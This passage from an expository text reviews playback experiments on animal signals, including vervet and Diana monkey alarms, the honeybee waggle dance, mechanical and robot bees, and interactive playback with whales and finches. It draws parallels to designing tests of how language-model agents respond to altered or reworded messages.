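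Larger troops might also make monkeys slower to flee. More animals to raise the alarm may mean more false alarms, which would make it worthwhile to look before running. And because the Samara troops were spread out, each monkey had fewer close neighbours to copy. The trial with nine monkeys fits this idea, since it was a rare case of the clustering that was common at Amboseli. But one trial is weak evidence, and the study did not vary troop size independently of the other differences between the sites.

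Ducheminsky acknowledges that neither distance nor troop size explains why the monkeys that did act were no more likely to choose a fitting response. A monkey 30 metres from the caller has less reason to flee, but if it does flee, it still has reason to choose an escape that suits the predator the call signals.

Different predators might explain this. Ducheminsky doubts it, because caracals and jackals stalk and pounce much as leopards do, and the Samara monkeys suffered at least as much predation overall. But the kind of predator may matter more than the overall rate of predation, since a jackal and a leopard may not make climbing a tree equally urgent. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, report that leopards regularly encountered and killed the Amboseli monkeys, more so than at their own South African site. In 16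 playbacks of male alarm barks to eight adult females at the South African site, they saw no predator-specific escape, although the monkeys looked towards the loudspeaker and some startled.

The calls may also have been less informative at Samara. Ducheminsky played mostly male calls, and Price and colleagues found that South African males give very similar barks at predators and during fights. A listener that cannot tell whether a bark signals a predator or a fight has good reason to look towards the caller first.

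The repetition also left out snake alarms, which had produced the clearest results at Amboseli. For monkeys on the ground, the reported differences between responses to leopard and eagle calls passed the 5% threshold for running into cover, but not for running into trees or looking up. For monkeys already in trees, no difference between the two calls passed it. The repetition was therefore testing the weaker part of the original result. However, Ducheminsky notes that in closely related green monkeys, snake calls were less likely than leopard calls to bring an appropriate response, so snake calls may not always be more effective.

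The studies also measured looking differently. The clearest effects at Amboseli were increases in looking up or down over 10 seconds, counted for any monkey on film. Ducheminsky found no such searching among first responses. If a monkey glanced at the loudspeaker and then scanned the sky, the Amboseli study would have counted it as looking up, but at Samara its first response would have been a look towards the sound. Ducheminsky did score avoidance over the full 10 seconds, and the monkeys' responses still did not match the calls.

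Responses also vary with age. For *Age differences in the responses of vervet monkeys* (2023), Dubreuil, Barrett and colleagues later played land-predator alarms and other calls at Samara. Monkeys under two years old took strong evasive action whoever had called, which the researchers attribute to a general startle at loud, abrupt noises. Responses weakened with age, sooner for other calls than for alarms. Adults were as likely to become more vigilant as to flee. The researchers suggest that young monkeys learn these milder responses from adults, whose behaviour suits local conditions.

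This matters for the Amboseli table too, because every audience included at least two young monkeys and a trial counted if even one monkey ran. In some of those trials, the only runner may have been a startled youngster. But a general startle cannot easily explain why leopard calls produced more runners than snake calls, unless leopard calls are more startling even at equal loudness.

None of these explanations has been enough on its own. The most plausible account is that the Samara monkeys usually looked for more evidence before acting because they were more widely scattered, faced different land predators and heard calls that could also signal a fight. Testing this would require playing all three kinds of alarm to both large and small groups, over the same range of distances, and scoring the responses the same way.

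### Noticing a signal and acting on its content

At Amboseli, the type of alarm call alone could change what at least some vervets did, with no predator present. This is a more modest conclusion than the familiar story, in which each call sends every monkey into the right escape. The Samara results show that vervets can reliably notice an alarm without usually fleeing, and without any detectable tendency to match their escape to the predator. These results do not refute the Amboseli claim, which was about how likely each response was, and most of the Amboseli monkeys may have stayed put too. But an experimenter cannot assume that a content effect found in one population will appear in another.

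A monkey that looks towards the loudspeaker has noticed the call. Looking may also be a sensible response, since the caller's behaviour could reveal what the danger is. But a monkey looks towards the loudspeaker after both leopard and eagle calls, so the look is no evidence that it has distinguished between them. Looking up after an eagle call and down after a snake call is much better evidence, even if the monkey never moves. Fleeing is not necessarily better evidence than looking, because a frightened monkey may run in any direction.

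Playback can also make a careful receiver look unresponsive. A monkey that hears a recorded leopard alarm may look for a leopard, find none and go back to feeding. Its final behaviour is then the same as that of a monkey that ignored the call.

The same problem would arise with the executor in the payments team. Suppose an experimenter changes the coordinator's message to warn falsely that an invoice duplicates an earlier one, number 412. The executor might acknowledge the warning and pay anyway, which would show only that it had noticed a message. Or it might open invoice 412, find that the two are different and then pay. Both runs end in payment, but in the second the executor has acted on the content of the message. To distinguish them, the experimenter needs to record which documents the executor opened as well as whether it paid, and compare the results with runs in which the warning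 names a different invoice.

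## Changing what a signal says: the honeybee dance and artificial signals

The Amboseli team had to judge which movements suited which predator. Honeybees allow a stricter test because a bee's dance indicates a place. An experimenter can alter the dance, work out where the bees that follow it should go, and post an observer there.

### The dance and the odour theory

A saucer of honey left outdoors may attract no bees for hours or days, but soon after one bee finds it, many more arrive, as Visscher describes in *Dance Language* (2003). The finder recruits them inside the dark hive. If the food is more than about 100 metres away, she performs a waggle dance on the vertical comb. She runs in a straight line while wagging her body about 13 times a second, circles back to where she started, and runs again.

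The direction of the run represents the direction of the food relative to the sun, as Gadagkar explains in *The Honeybee Dance-Language Controversy* (1996). Straight up stands for the sun's compass bearing, so

angle of the run from vertical = bearing of the food − bearing of the sun

If the sun is in the south (180°) and the food is in the west (270°), the run points 90° to the right of vertical. Longer runs indicate more distant food, and the scale differs between races of bee. A full circuit of 2.5 seconds corresponds to about 200 metres in Egyptian bees, 300 in Italian bees and 500 in German bees. Dancers judge distance by how much scenery they fly past, as Scientific American reported in 2001, so a dance can indicate the wrong distance even when nobody has interfered with it.

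The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out this code over decades and received a Nobel Prize in 1973. In 1923 he wrongly reported that bees dance in small circles for nectar and waggle for pollen. He was misled because he had put his sugar water close to the hive while the pollen came from farther away, so the type of food and its distance varied together, as Bee Craft's *How Karl von Frisch deciphered the waggle dance* recounts.

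Adrian Wenner, Patrick Wells and their colleagues thought he had also misjudged what the dance does. They accepted that the dance matches the food's location but argued that recruits find the food by smell. A returning forager carries the scent of what she has collected and may leave her own scent at the site. Wenner's group found that scent fed into a hive on one day influenced recruitment on the next. After further experiments with three feeding sites in a line, each 200 metres from the hive, they concluded that smell best explained their results.

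Both theories predict that recruits will gather at the food, because the dance and the odour come from the same forager and lead to the same place. Their arrival therefore cannot settle the dispute. Von Frisch's supporters accepted that bees can find food by smell, so proving that would not have settled it either. The open question was whether recruits could also use the dance, and answering it required making the dance and the odour point to different places.

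### Dancers and followers with different suns

In an experiment published in 1975, James Gould of Princeton University changed the direction that followers read from a honeybee's dance. Bees dancing in view of a bright lamp treat it as the sun and measure their angles from it instead of from vertical. Gould painted over the dancers' ocelli, three simple eyes that sense the intensity of light, so that they would disregard the lamp and keep using gravity. The followers, whose ocelli were unpainted, read the dance against the lamp.

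Suppose the food lies 60° to the right of the sun. The painted dancer's run points 60° to the right of vertical. If the lamp is 90° to the right of vertical, the run points 30° to the left of the lamp, which a follower treats as the sun. Once outside, the follower should fly 30° to the left of the real sun and miss the food by 90°.

Gould found recruits arriving where the altered reading should have led them. Odour cannot easily explain this, because the dancers had been visiting the real food, and any scent they left should have drawn recruits to it. The lamp might bias the followers' flights in some other way, but that bias would have to match the angle between the lamp and the dance. The design is therefore most convincing when moving the lamp shifts the recruits' flight direction by the same angle.

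Gould's experiment did not end the dispute. Gadagkar attributes this mainly to the use of live dancers, since nobody could be sure of everything a live dancer conveys. A dancing bee makes sounds, gives off odours and stirs the air, and Gould had changed only the reference against which followers read the angle of her dance.

### A mechanical dancer

Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues (1992), in *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model*, replaced the dancing bee with a machine. It had a brass body coated in beeswax and a piece of razor blade for wings. A computer controlled its path, waggling and wing vibrations separately, and every tenth circuit it stopped and dispensed a drop of scented sugar water. The machine had never been outside, so it could not have left a scent at any site.

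To test direction, the researchers placed eight scented baits without food in a circle, 370 metres from the hive and 45° apart. They ran two experiments on consecutive days, with the wind in the same direction, and moved the target by 90° for the second. Observers counted 22 bees in one experiment and 33 in the other. About 80% were at the bait that the dance indicated, compared with 12.5% if the bees had spread evenly.

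The results for distance were weaker. With seven baits in a line 100 to 1,500 metres from the hive, most bees searched near the hive whatever distance the machine indicated. But when its dance indicated 1,500 metres, 20% and 36% of the bees in two experiments appeared at the three farthest baits, compared with 4% and 7% when it indicated 250 metres. A motionless model that offered the same kind of food brought very few bees to any bait beyond 100 metres.

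The researchers then made parts of the dance conflict. When the duration of the waggle run indicated one distance and that of the return run another, the bees' searches matched the waggle run. In another version, the machine waggled on one of its return runs, so the waggling pointed one way and the figure of eight the other. About half the bees went where the waggling pointed, and fewer than a tenth followed the figure of eight.

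Moving the waggling to *both* return runs recruited no bees. The researchers watched the hive and saw that the followers could not predict where the next waggle run would take place, so they hurried over to it and arrived too late. This dance contained the same directional information as the successful version, so someone who had seen only the empty baits might have concluded that bees ignore the direction of waggling.

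The machine may also have accidentally given conflicting signals about distance. Its wings always vibrated at 280 cycles per second, but live dancers' wings vibrate at about 315 for food 50 metres away and 207 for food 1,600 metres away. Michelsen and colleagues suggest that followers may have taken the vibration to mean a short distance and the long waggle run to mean a long one, which could explain why so many searched near the hive.

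The machine also had faults unrelated to the code. Bees tended to attack it unless it had first spent 12 hours in the hive absorbing the colony's odour. When the researchers heated it to imitate a dancer's warm body, bees attacked it heavily above 34°C. Several earlier models had greatly interested the bees but recruited none, and this one recruited only a tenth to a fifth as many as live dancers do.

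Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*, object that Michelsen's team neither filmed the followers nor tracked their flights, and that scent at the baits may have guided the bees. Scent may well have helped them over the last stretch, but it does not explain why the crowd moved by 90° when the dance did, since all eight baits were scented and the wind had not changed. A more serious limitation is that the bees were unmarked. One bee could have visited several baits or returned to the same one, so the 55 sightings may represent fewer than 55 bees.

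### Where recruits actually fly

Radar let researchers track recruits without placing baits along the route. In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) caught recruits as they left the hive and fitted them with small radar transponders. Bees released at the hive flew to the neighbourhood of the food, but few found the feeder itself. The researchers carried other recruits to a different release point. These bees flew roughly the course that would have taken them from the hive to the food, and so ended up in the wrong place. If they had been tracking an odour to its source, they should have headed for the food from the new release point.

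Here the dance itself was normal and only the receiver's starting point had changed. The prediction therefore assumes that recruits treat the dance as an instruction to fly a certain distance in a certain direction. Werner, Gallistel and Menzel (2023) tested this assumption by tracking displaced recruits in territory the bees knew. The bees first flew straight, in approximately the danced direction, but their later searches were biased towards the food's true location. This suggests that recruits can also convert the dance into a place on a remembered map. *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structure* (Wang, Chen and Menzel, 2025) examines whether recruits also expect to meet landmarks that the dancer used. Such findings make a displacement experiment harder to score, because a bee that corrects its course towards the food may have understood the dance better than one that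 flies to the predicted wrong place.

Landgraf and colleagues combined radar with a robot. In an early trial, bees that had met the robot left the hive but flew to their old feeders. *RoboBee speaks honeybee dance language*, a news report, concluded that the robot had prompted them to forage without conveying where to go. This is consistent with a presence effect and no content effect, although the report describes no control that would show whether the bees would have left anyway.

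The 2018 paper describes trials over 13 days in 2011. The researchers had trained bees to visit two feeders, A and B, each 200 metres from the hive. They removed the feeders and set the robot to indicate whichever one had not recently supplied food, or a third site, C, that had never had a feeder. They recorded 80 instances of a bee following the robot for at least three waggle runs, but could track only four bees, on eight flights:

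| Bee | Waggle runs followed before the flight | Robot indicated | Bee flew to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ng62, had fed only at A | 31 | B | B, then A |
| ng71, had fed at B the day before | 47 | C | Between B and C, then B |
| ny18, had fed at both | A few, without close following | A | B |
| ny18, later that day | 14 | A | A |
| ny18, later still | 29 | B | B, then A |
| ny47, had fed at A | 3, more than two hours earlier | B | A |
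| ny47, two further flights | None | B or C | A both times |

All four flights that came after close following began at least roughly in the direction the robot indicated. The other four went to a remembered feeder, as bees often do after natural dances. Ng62's flight is the most persuasive, because she went first to a place where she had never fed. The evidence from ny18 is weaker, since she knew both feeders and might have been checking them in turn. The bees also chose whether to follow, so those that did may have been more inclined to explore. Landgraf and colleagues call the numbers anecdotal.

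None of these experiments is decisive alone, but they have different weaknesses. Gould could not fully control his live dancers, the mechanical bee experiments relied on scented baits, and the radar studies either used live dancers or, in the robot's case, tracked only a handful of bees. An odour theory would need a separate explanation for each result, while the dance code predicted the direction of travel in all of them. The evidence that recruits use the dance is therefore strong, though it is stronger for direction than for distance.

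### Signals that answer back

The mechanical bee did not respond when followers begged for food. Many animals exchange signals, and a recording that does not change when they reply may seem odd to them. In interactive playback, the experimenter changes the signal during the trial in response to what the animal does.

*Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) describes such an exchange with a humpback whale named Twain. On 19 August 2021, off Alaska, the team played a recorded "whup", which researchers believe is a contact call. Twain began to call after the first three broadcasts, and from then on the team timed each broadcast to fit her calls. In 20 minutes they played the recording 38 times and recorded 36 calls from her. They recorded no whups in the 20 minutes before or after. Observers who did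 not know when the sounds were playing noted her behaviour at the surface, which the team later divided into phases of engagement, agitation and departure. The delays between her calls and the broadcasts were much more likely to match during engagement than during agitation.

This is reasonable evidence that the playback affected Twain's calling, but not evidence of what a whup means, because the team played her only one recording, with no other call for comparison. Archived recordings had drawn no such response on other days, but those trials involved different whales and circumstances. The recording played to Twain was made the day before in a group that included her, and might have been her own call. Familiarity alone can affect how animals respond. In *Social familiarity strengthens neural and vocal responses to conspecific calls* (2026), male zebra finches answered recordings of a familiar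 female more often and faster than those of strangers.

It is also unclear how much the interaction itself contributed, because the team never played Twain the same call on a fixed schedule. The experimenters were adjusting their timing to hers, so they partly produced the matching delays themselves. They planned the analysis only after the event. They acknowledge that they could vary only the timing, and suggest that this may have frustrated or bored her.

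Experiments with zebra finches come closer to separating these factors. In *AI-powered playbacks engage in flexible vocal interactions with zebra finches*, James, Hoffman and colleagues analysed more than 1.5 million calls that females made during exchanges. The birds' calling rates were correlated, and the birds were selective about which calls they answered and rapidly altered the acoustic structure of their own. Some of these features weakened when the birds heard playback that did not respond to them. The team therefore built ZF-AIM, a generative model that responds to a bird with new calls in real time. When the birds interacted with ZF-AIM, their calling regained key features of a natural exchange. A 2026 version of the work, *Leveraging AI-powered interactive playbacks to decipher rules of communication in zebra finches*, reports that non-interactive playback did not restore these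 features.

The researchers then disabled parts of the model. The birds kept responding as long as the timing of its calls was suitable and predictive, but they showed their usual acoustic flexibility only when the structure of the calls was also right. So a bird's reply is poor evidence that it is attending to the acoustic detail of what it hears. Changes in the structure of its replies are better evidence, though they do not show what, if anything, the calls mean. Nobody can yet alter a finch call in a way that predicts a particular action, as Gould could with a dance.

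Interactive playback makes the exchange more natural but gives the researcher less control. Each bird hears a different series of sounds, which depends partly on its own behaviour. If a lively bird draws more calls from the model and then calls more itself, cause and effect run in both directions. With a generative model, the researcher also does not choose the individual sounds, and the model may reproduce some feature of natural calls that nobody has identified. *Playback experiments* (McGregor 2000) treats interactive playback separately because it raises its own problems of design and analysis.

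Researchers regain some control when the playback follows a fixed rule for responding. Benichov (2016), in *The Forebrain Song System Mediates Predictive Call Timing*, used a robot that first called once a second and measured when each finch tended to answer. In the next session, the robot called during that window to test whether the bird would shift its timing to avoid the overlap. In *Cadences of the collective* (2026), a male frog started each trial by calling, which triggered a sound the researchers had chosen after a delay they had set in advance. Researchers can also record an interactive session and play it later to a second animal. This animal hears the same sounds in the same order, but they no longer respond to what it does, so a difference in behaviour between the two animals suggests that the interaction affected them.

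### Altering messages between agents

Suppose the executor in the payments team has eight unpaid invoices and the coordinator recommends paying the third. An experimenter changes "third" to "seventh" and changes nothing else. If receiving a message only makes the executor hastier, it may pay more invoices, but it has no reason to switch from the third to the seventh. Payments that follow the altered number are evidence of a content effect, as were the bees recruited to the wrong bait. Researchers have tested language models in the same way by reversing the conclusions of their messages.

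The experimenter should vary the target between runs. The executor might favour the seventh invoice because it is the smallest or the last on the list, so a single successful alteration would prove little. If the experimenter names each of the eight invoices in turn and the executor pays the one named each time, a preference for any one invoice cannot explain the result. An edited message may also succeed because it reads as more emphatic than the original, so the experimenter should put the unaltered recommendation through the same editing process and use that version for comparison.

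A failed alteration needs to be interpreted just as carefully. If the message now names the seventh invoice but still gives the third one's supplier and amount, it contradicts itself, as the mechanical bee may have done with its wing vibrations. An executor that pays neither invoice, or stops to ask which one the coordinator meant, has read the message closely. An altered message may also fail because it arrives in an unfamiliar format or when the executor isn't expecting one, like the waggle runs that the followers reached too late. Before concluding that the executor ignores content, the experimenter should check that an unaltered message still works when delivered in the same way.

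If the executor asks a question, a frozen message provides no answer, and the executor may disregard a coordinator that never replies. A live coordinator can reply but may write something different in every run. Because the agents are software, the experimenter can let them talk, save the whole exchange, and then restart the executor just before the decisive message with only the invoice number changed. Any earlier mention of the old number has to change too, or the executor will receive two conflicting recommendations.

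## Separating a signal's meaning from its sound and its setting

A receiver that responds differently when a signal changes has noticed the change, but it may know the two versions only as different sounds that call for different movements. People can ignore sound when they compare words. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) gives the example of "treachery", which means much the same as "deceit" but sounds more like "lechery", a word with a different meaning. An experimenter can't ask a monkey which of its calls are alike, but can play one call until the monkey stops responding and then see which other calls it also ignores.

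### Habituation tests with vervets

Ethologists borrowed this method from research on human infants (Seyfarth and Cheney, 2003, *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*). Researchers measure how strongly an animal normally responds to each of two calls. They then play one call repeatedly until the response fades (habituation), and play the second call. If the animal responds to the second call much less than it normally would, habituation has transferred, and the animal presumably treats the two calls as alike in some respect. A response of normal strength suggests that the animal treats them as different. Researchers can find out which kind of similarity matters by choosing calls that differ in sound, meaning or both.

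In 1988 Cheney and Seyfarth published tests of this kind with vervets. When females meet a neighbouring group, they often give a long, loud trill called a "wrr". About 45% of these encounters involve only wrrs. Others escalate into chases and fights, during which females often give a "chutter" (researchers also use this name for the snake alarm). Wrrs and chutters sound different, but both indicate another group. Females that had habituated to repeated playback of one individual's wrr responded just as weakly to her chutter.

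Alarm calls gave the opposite result. A vervet that repeatedly heard the same individual's leopard alarm, with no leopard near, soon stopped responding. When the researchers then played that individual's eagle alarm, the vervet responded as strongly as if a vervet had sighted an eagle.

*Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys* (Allen, 2013) reports that habituation transferred from wrr to chutter only when both calls came from the same individual. The listeners had therefore stopped heeding one caller on one subject, even when she used a different call, but had not dismissed chutters in general. A shared voice alone cannot explain this, because habituation did not transfer between leopard and eagle alarms, which also came from a single caller. A female's wrr and chutter may still sound more alike to vervets than they do to people. Seyfarth and Cheney acknowledge that animals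 might not agree with human judgements of which calls sound different.

In a similar experiment with meerkats, researchers found no transfer and concluded that the caller's identity was irrelevant to how meerkats respond to alarms. But meerkats can recognise one another's voices. Allen and two colleagues placed loudspeakers on opposite sides of a meerkat and played two close calls about four seconds apart, too short a time for one meerkat to have moved between them. The listener became more vigilant and was more likely to look towards the second loudspeaker when both calls came from the same individual than when they came from two. A meerkat may know who raised a false alarm and still respond to the next one, because ignoring a true alarm could be fatal.

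### A leopard's growl and a leopard alarm

The sounds differ much more in an experiment with Diana monkeys, which live in West African forests. Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a non-human primate*, played both predators' own sounds and the alarm calls that males give to those predators. A leopard's growl sounds nothing like a male's leopard alarm, but females normally respond to either with their own leopard alarm, which differs from the male's. They likewise respond to an eagle's shriek or a male's eagle alarm with their own eagle alarm.

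Each trial consisted of two sounds separated by five minutes of silence. In some trials the sounds were similar in both acoustics and meaning. In the others, the females responded as follows:

| First sound | Sound five minutes later | Meaning | Response to the later sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male's leopard alarm | Leopard's growl | Same | No alarm calls |
| Male's leopard alarm | Eagle's shriek | Different | Eagle alarms |
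| Male's eagle alarm | Eagle's shriek | Same | No alarm calls |
| Male's eagle alarm | Leopard's growl | Different | Leopard alarms |

The females therefore still responded less when the sound changed greatly, but not when the meaning changed. Seyfarth and Cheney suggest that a female who hears a male's leopard alarm stores the information that a leopard is present. A growl from the same place five minutes later gives her no new information, so she stays silent. If so, the procedure is closer to priming, in which an earlier event changes how an animal responds to a later one, than to the vervet experiments, in which a caller repeatedly gave false alarms.

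### Arousal, association and shared responses

General arousal or fatigue cannot explain these results. If a male's alarm had just left the females agitated or too tired to call, it should have affected their responses to both growls and shrieks. The vervets' strong response to an eagle alarm after many leopard alarms also rules out general fatigue.

Learned association is a more serious alternative. Seyfarth and Cheney discuss a proposal by the psychologist Roger Thompson that animals group two sounds together because they have learned to give the same response to both. They would then need no idea of a leopard. In the Diana monkey experiment, the sounds with the same meaning also made females give the same alarm. A female who has just given a series of leopard alarms may be less ready to give another, whatever prompts it, but still ready to give eagle alarms. The vervet results have a similar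 weakness, since wrrs and chutters both call for attention to a rival group, while leopard and eagle alarms call for different escapes. Seyfarth and Cheney conceded in 2003 that no experiment clearly separated the two explanations for the calls that monkeys give.

Allen considers another version of the objection, that vervets may connect wrrs with chutters because both occur when groups meet. Allen replies that alarm calls all occur when a predator is near, yet habituation did not transfer between them, so the monkeys must have learned to group some situations and separate others. This is a good argument against the crude account that any shared setting links two calls, but a weaker one against associative learning in general, because an animal can learn quite specific associations.

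Other field experiments suggest that learning matters. Wheeler, Fahy and Tiddi (2019), in *Experimental evidence for heterospecific alarm signal recognition via associative learning*, set out to teach wild capuchin monkeys to associate unfamiliar sounds with predators. Zuberbühler (2000) played chimpanzee alarm calls to Diana monkeys and, five minutes later, a leopard's growls. Some monkeys seemed to understand that the chimpanzees' calls meant a leopard, while others hid quietly, apparently because they did not. Such differences within one species would be surprising if the calls worked directly on the monkeys' emotions, without any learning.

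An experiment with rats suggests how researchers could separate a shared meaning from a shared response. Seyfarth and Cheney describe how Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then made one of the rewards less attractive. The rats cut back only on the action that produced that reward. They had therefore learned which action led to which reward, not merely acquired two habits. To test alarm calls the same way, researchers would change what a monkey should do about leopards, then see whether its responses to leopard growls and leopard alarms both changed without further training. This would be very hard to arrange in a forest but is easy with software agents.

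### The same call in a different setting

The experiments above compared different sounds, but researchers can also play the same call in different settings to change what it probably means. The South African vervets' bark suits this test because it may signal a predator or a fight. Deshpande and colleagues played a male's bark to each of their eight females twice, once while her group was in an aggressive encounter with its neighbours and once when no other group was around. During encounters, they chose females that were at least 30 metres from the fighting and taking no interest in it.

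The females looked towards the loudspeaker for longer and were more vigilant when there was no encounter. Half of them startled at the bark then, compared with none during an encounter. Whether the male had originally barked at a predator or in a fight made no detectable difference. The researchers reason that a fight accounts for a bark, whereas a bark without one may mean a hidden predator. However, a fight is also noisy and distracting, which could have weakened the response to any sound. Playing a neutral call in both settings would have tested this. The experiment also used only two recordings, both from the same male.

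Putty-nosed monkeys in Nigeria have an even harder problem, because the adult male in each group uses two loud calls, "hacks" and "pyows", for many purposes. In *Female Putty-Nosed Monkeys Use Experimentally Altered Contextual Information*, Arnold and Zuberbühler (2013) looked for what had prompted 168 natural calling bouts. Of the 41 bouts that began with hacks, only seven were responses to eagles. Eight followed a falling tree or breaking branch, and 22 followed another male's hacks. Of the 127 bouts of pyows, 57 had no apparent cause.

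The researchers then ran 36 trials, six with each of six females. In each trial, a female heard an eagle's shrieks, a falling tree or nothing, and 20 seconds later five hacks or five pyows. The table shows the median time females spent looking in the most relevant direction during the 20 seconds after the male's calls began.

| What came before | Looking up after hacks | Looking towards the caller after pyows |
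|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Eagle shrieks | 0.9 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Falling tree | 0.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

The females searched the sky when they heard hacks without an obvious cause, but hardly looked up if a tree had just fallen. This suggests that females infer an eagle from hacks only when nothing else explains the calls. When they heard pyows without an obvious cause, they looked towards the male, whose posture might show whether he had seen something.

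The sample was small, and the significance of the pairwise comparisons depended on how the researchers tested them. All six females looked up for longer after hacks alone than after hacks preceded by a falling tree. If the falling tree made no difference, each female would have an even chance of showing this pattern, so the probability of all six doing so would be

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

Arnold and Zuberbühler made three comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The result meets that threshold only because they had predicted the direction of the difference and tested only for a difference in that direction. Testing for both directions would double the p-value to 0.031, which is above the threshold. The overall test across the three conditions was more convincing, with a p-value of 0.003.

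The earlier sound might also have distracted the females or satisfied their urge to look around. But it did not generally discourage them from looking up, since they tended to look up *longer* after pyows when they had first heard a falling tree or an eagle's shriek. A larger problem is that eagle shrieks and falling trees reduced looking up by similar amounts after hacks. The researchers had predicted this because they thought the females could tell from the shrieks where the eagle was. If the researchers are right, looking times alone cannot show whether a female who barely looks up has decided that there is no eagle or already knows where it is.

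### Green monkeys that had seen a leopard or a snake

Price and Fischer (2013), in *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey*, varied both the call and the setting in the same experiment. Female green monkeys in Senegal give similar-sounding chirps when they encounter leopards and snakes. Leopard chirps tend to be longer and start at a higher pitch. A statistical classifier assigned 75% of the chirps to the right predator.

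The researchers first needed a response that would show which predator a monkey expected. In 36 trials with model predators, the monkeys stood on their hind legs about equally often for leopards and snakes, so standing could not distinguish the two. But they always climbed more than two metres up a tree for the leopard model, whereas the snake model at most made them jump to a lower height. The experiment could therefore use climbing to test for a leopard-specific response, but it had no equivalent measure for snakes.

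Ten monkeys each went through seven conditions, at least a week apart. In three conditions, they saw no model and heard a harmless bird's call, leopard chirps or snake chirps. In the other four, they saw a leopard or snake model and then, within an hour, heard leopard or snake chirps. The chirps matched the model in two of these four conditions and conflicted with it in the other two.

The monkeys responded more often to chirps than to bird calls. They were also more likely to climb above two metres after leopard chirps than after snake chirps. Having seen a leopard model increased this response slightly, but the effect of the models was not significant (p = 0.19). The setting did affect how long the monkeys stayed in a tree. They were more likely to stay for over 200 seconds if they had seen the leopard model, and leopard chirps prolonged their stay mostly in that case.

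Perhaps the call determined the immediate escape, and the monkey's memory of the leopard influenced how long it stayed. Price and Fischer also suggest that the monkeys may have seen the models too long before the playback for this to affect their first response, or that ten monkeys may have been too few to detect a small effect. They acknowledge that leopard chirps may be more urgent, since excited callers of many species give longer and higher calls. This urgency would explain the climbing even if the chirps don't refer to leopards.

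The design also lacked a condition in which monkeys saw the leopard model and then heard a harmless bird. Monkeys that have recently seen a leopard may stay in trees longer whatever they hear, so the experiment cannot show how much any chirp added to the effect of the model. An experimenter who varies both signal and setting needs a neutral signal in every setting.

### Receivers that already know something

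An experienced receiver may follow a signal closely and still not use the information in it. In *Informational conflicts created by the waggle dance*, Grüter, Balbuena and Farina (2008) studied honeybees that had already collected food at one place and then followed a dance indicating another. The dancer carried a food scent that the followers knew. In 93% of cases the followers went back to the place they remembered, and they usually did so even after following five or more waggle runs.

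These bees may still have understood the dance. The radar and mechanical-bee experiments show that the dance can direct recruits to places where they have never fed. The dance and its scent seem mainly to remind an experienced bee that food is available again. A researcher who tested only experienced bees would find a strong presence effect and almost no content effect, and might wrongly conclude that the dance conveys no location.

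Male Diana monkeys show the reverse pattern. Discover's *When Facing Predators, Male Monkeys Do Whatever Females Tell Them* describes an experiment in which monkeys heard a predator and then alarm calls from the opposite sex, which sometimes indicated a different predator. Females gave the alarm that fitted the predator they had heard. Males gave the alarm that matched the females' calls, even when it contradicted what they had heard. However, the males' calls do not show which predator they expected, because a male might give the leopard alarm to match the females while watching the sky for an eagle.

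Experimenters can create the same conflict for a language-model agent by giving it evidence of its own that contradicts a message. As with the bees, the size of the content effect will depend on what information the receiver already has. The executor in the payments team might follow the coordinator closely when it has no approval record and ignore the coordinator when it has one, so a single figure for its responsiveness would be misleading.

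### Rewording messages between agents

A language model with fixed weights and no memory between runs does not habituate from one trial to the next. The nearest equivalent to a habituation test is to keep a message's meaning and change its wording, or to keep most of its wording and change its meaning.

Suppose the coordinator writes, "The manager has approved invoice 7." A reworded version might be, "Sign-off on number seven came through this morning," which shares almost no words with the original. "The manager has not approved invoice 7" differs from the original by one word and means the opposite. If the executor treats the first two messages alike and the third differently, it is sorting them by meaning. If it relied on superficial resemblance, it would group the first message with the third. The Diana monkey experiment did not include a pair of signals with nearly the same form but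 different meanings.

An experimenter can measure both effects by crossing two meanings with two wordings. In this invented example, the figures are the number of runs in 100 in which the executor pays:

| Message | Plain wording | Formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends paying | 70 | 60 |
| Recommends waiting | 10 | 20 |

The content effect is 70 − 10 = 60 percentage points with plain wording and 60 − 20 = 40 points with formal wording, an average of 50. Formal wording makes the executor follow both recommendations less closely, lowering payments by 10 points when the coordinator recommends paying and raising them by 10 when it recommends waiting. These changes average to zero, so the average alone would hide the effect of wording. The experimenter should report the effect of wording separately for each meaning and use several versions of each message.

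Rewording a message can also change its content or tone. "Sign-off came through this morning" adds a time, and many paraphrases sound more confident or urgent than the original. People who don't know the purpose of the test should check that each version makes the same recommendation equally strongly.

Even a perfect result would not answer Thompson's objection, because the executor may have learned in training to respond to many different approval messages with the same action. To test this, the experimenter can adapt the rat experiment and change what approval implies. For example, new instructions might require the executor to send approved invoices to a second manager before paying. If it does so for every wording of the approval, its response depends on what the messages indicate and on the current rules. If some wordings still trigger immediate payment, the executor is probably treating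 them as cues to pay.

Habituation within a run is also possible, because an agent usually sees the earlier messages in the same task. An experimenter could write a history in which the coordinator has wrongly warned five times that an invoice was a duplicate, then vary the sixth warning by rewording it, changing the problem it raises (for example, to a change in the supplier's bank details), or having it come from another agent. An executor that behaved like Cheney and Seyfarth's vervets would discount the reworded warning but still heed a warning about a different problem or from another agent. The comparison also needs a history in which the earlier warnings were correct, since five warnings of any kind might change how the executor treats the sixth.

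### What emergent codes carry

When agents invent their own code, the experimenter cannot write a paraphrase, because nobody knows what the symbols mean. The symbols may not stand for the categories people would use, even when the agents communicate successfully. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained agents to play a referential game with photographs of everyday objects. The two agents learned to play it well and came to represent the pictures in closely matching ways, but these representations did not capture what kind of object each picture showed. The agents could even play the game with images of random visual noise, which contain no objects. They had evidently found low-level visual features that distinguished one image from another, so an observer who labelled their symbols "dog" or "chair" would have been wrong.

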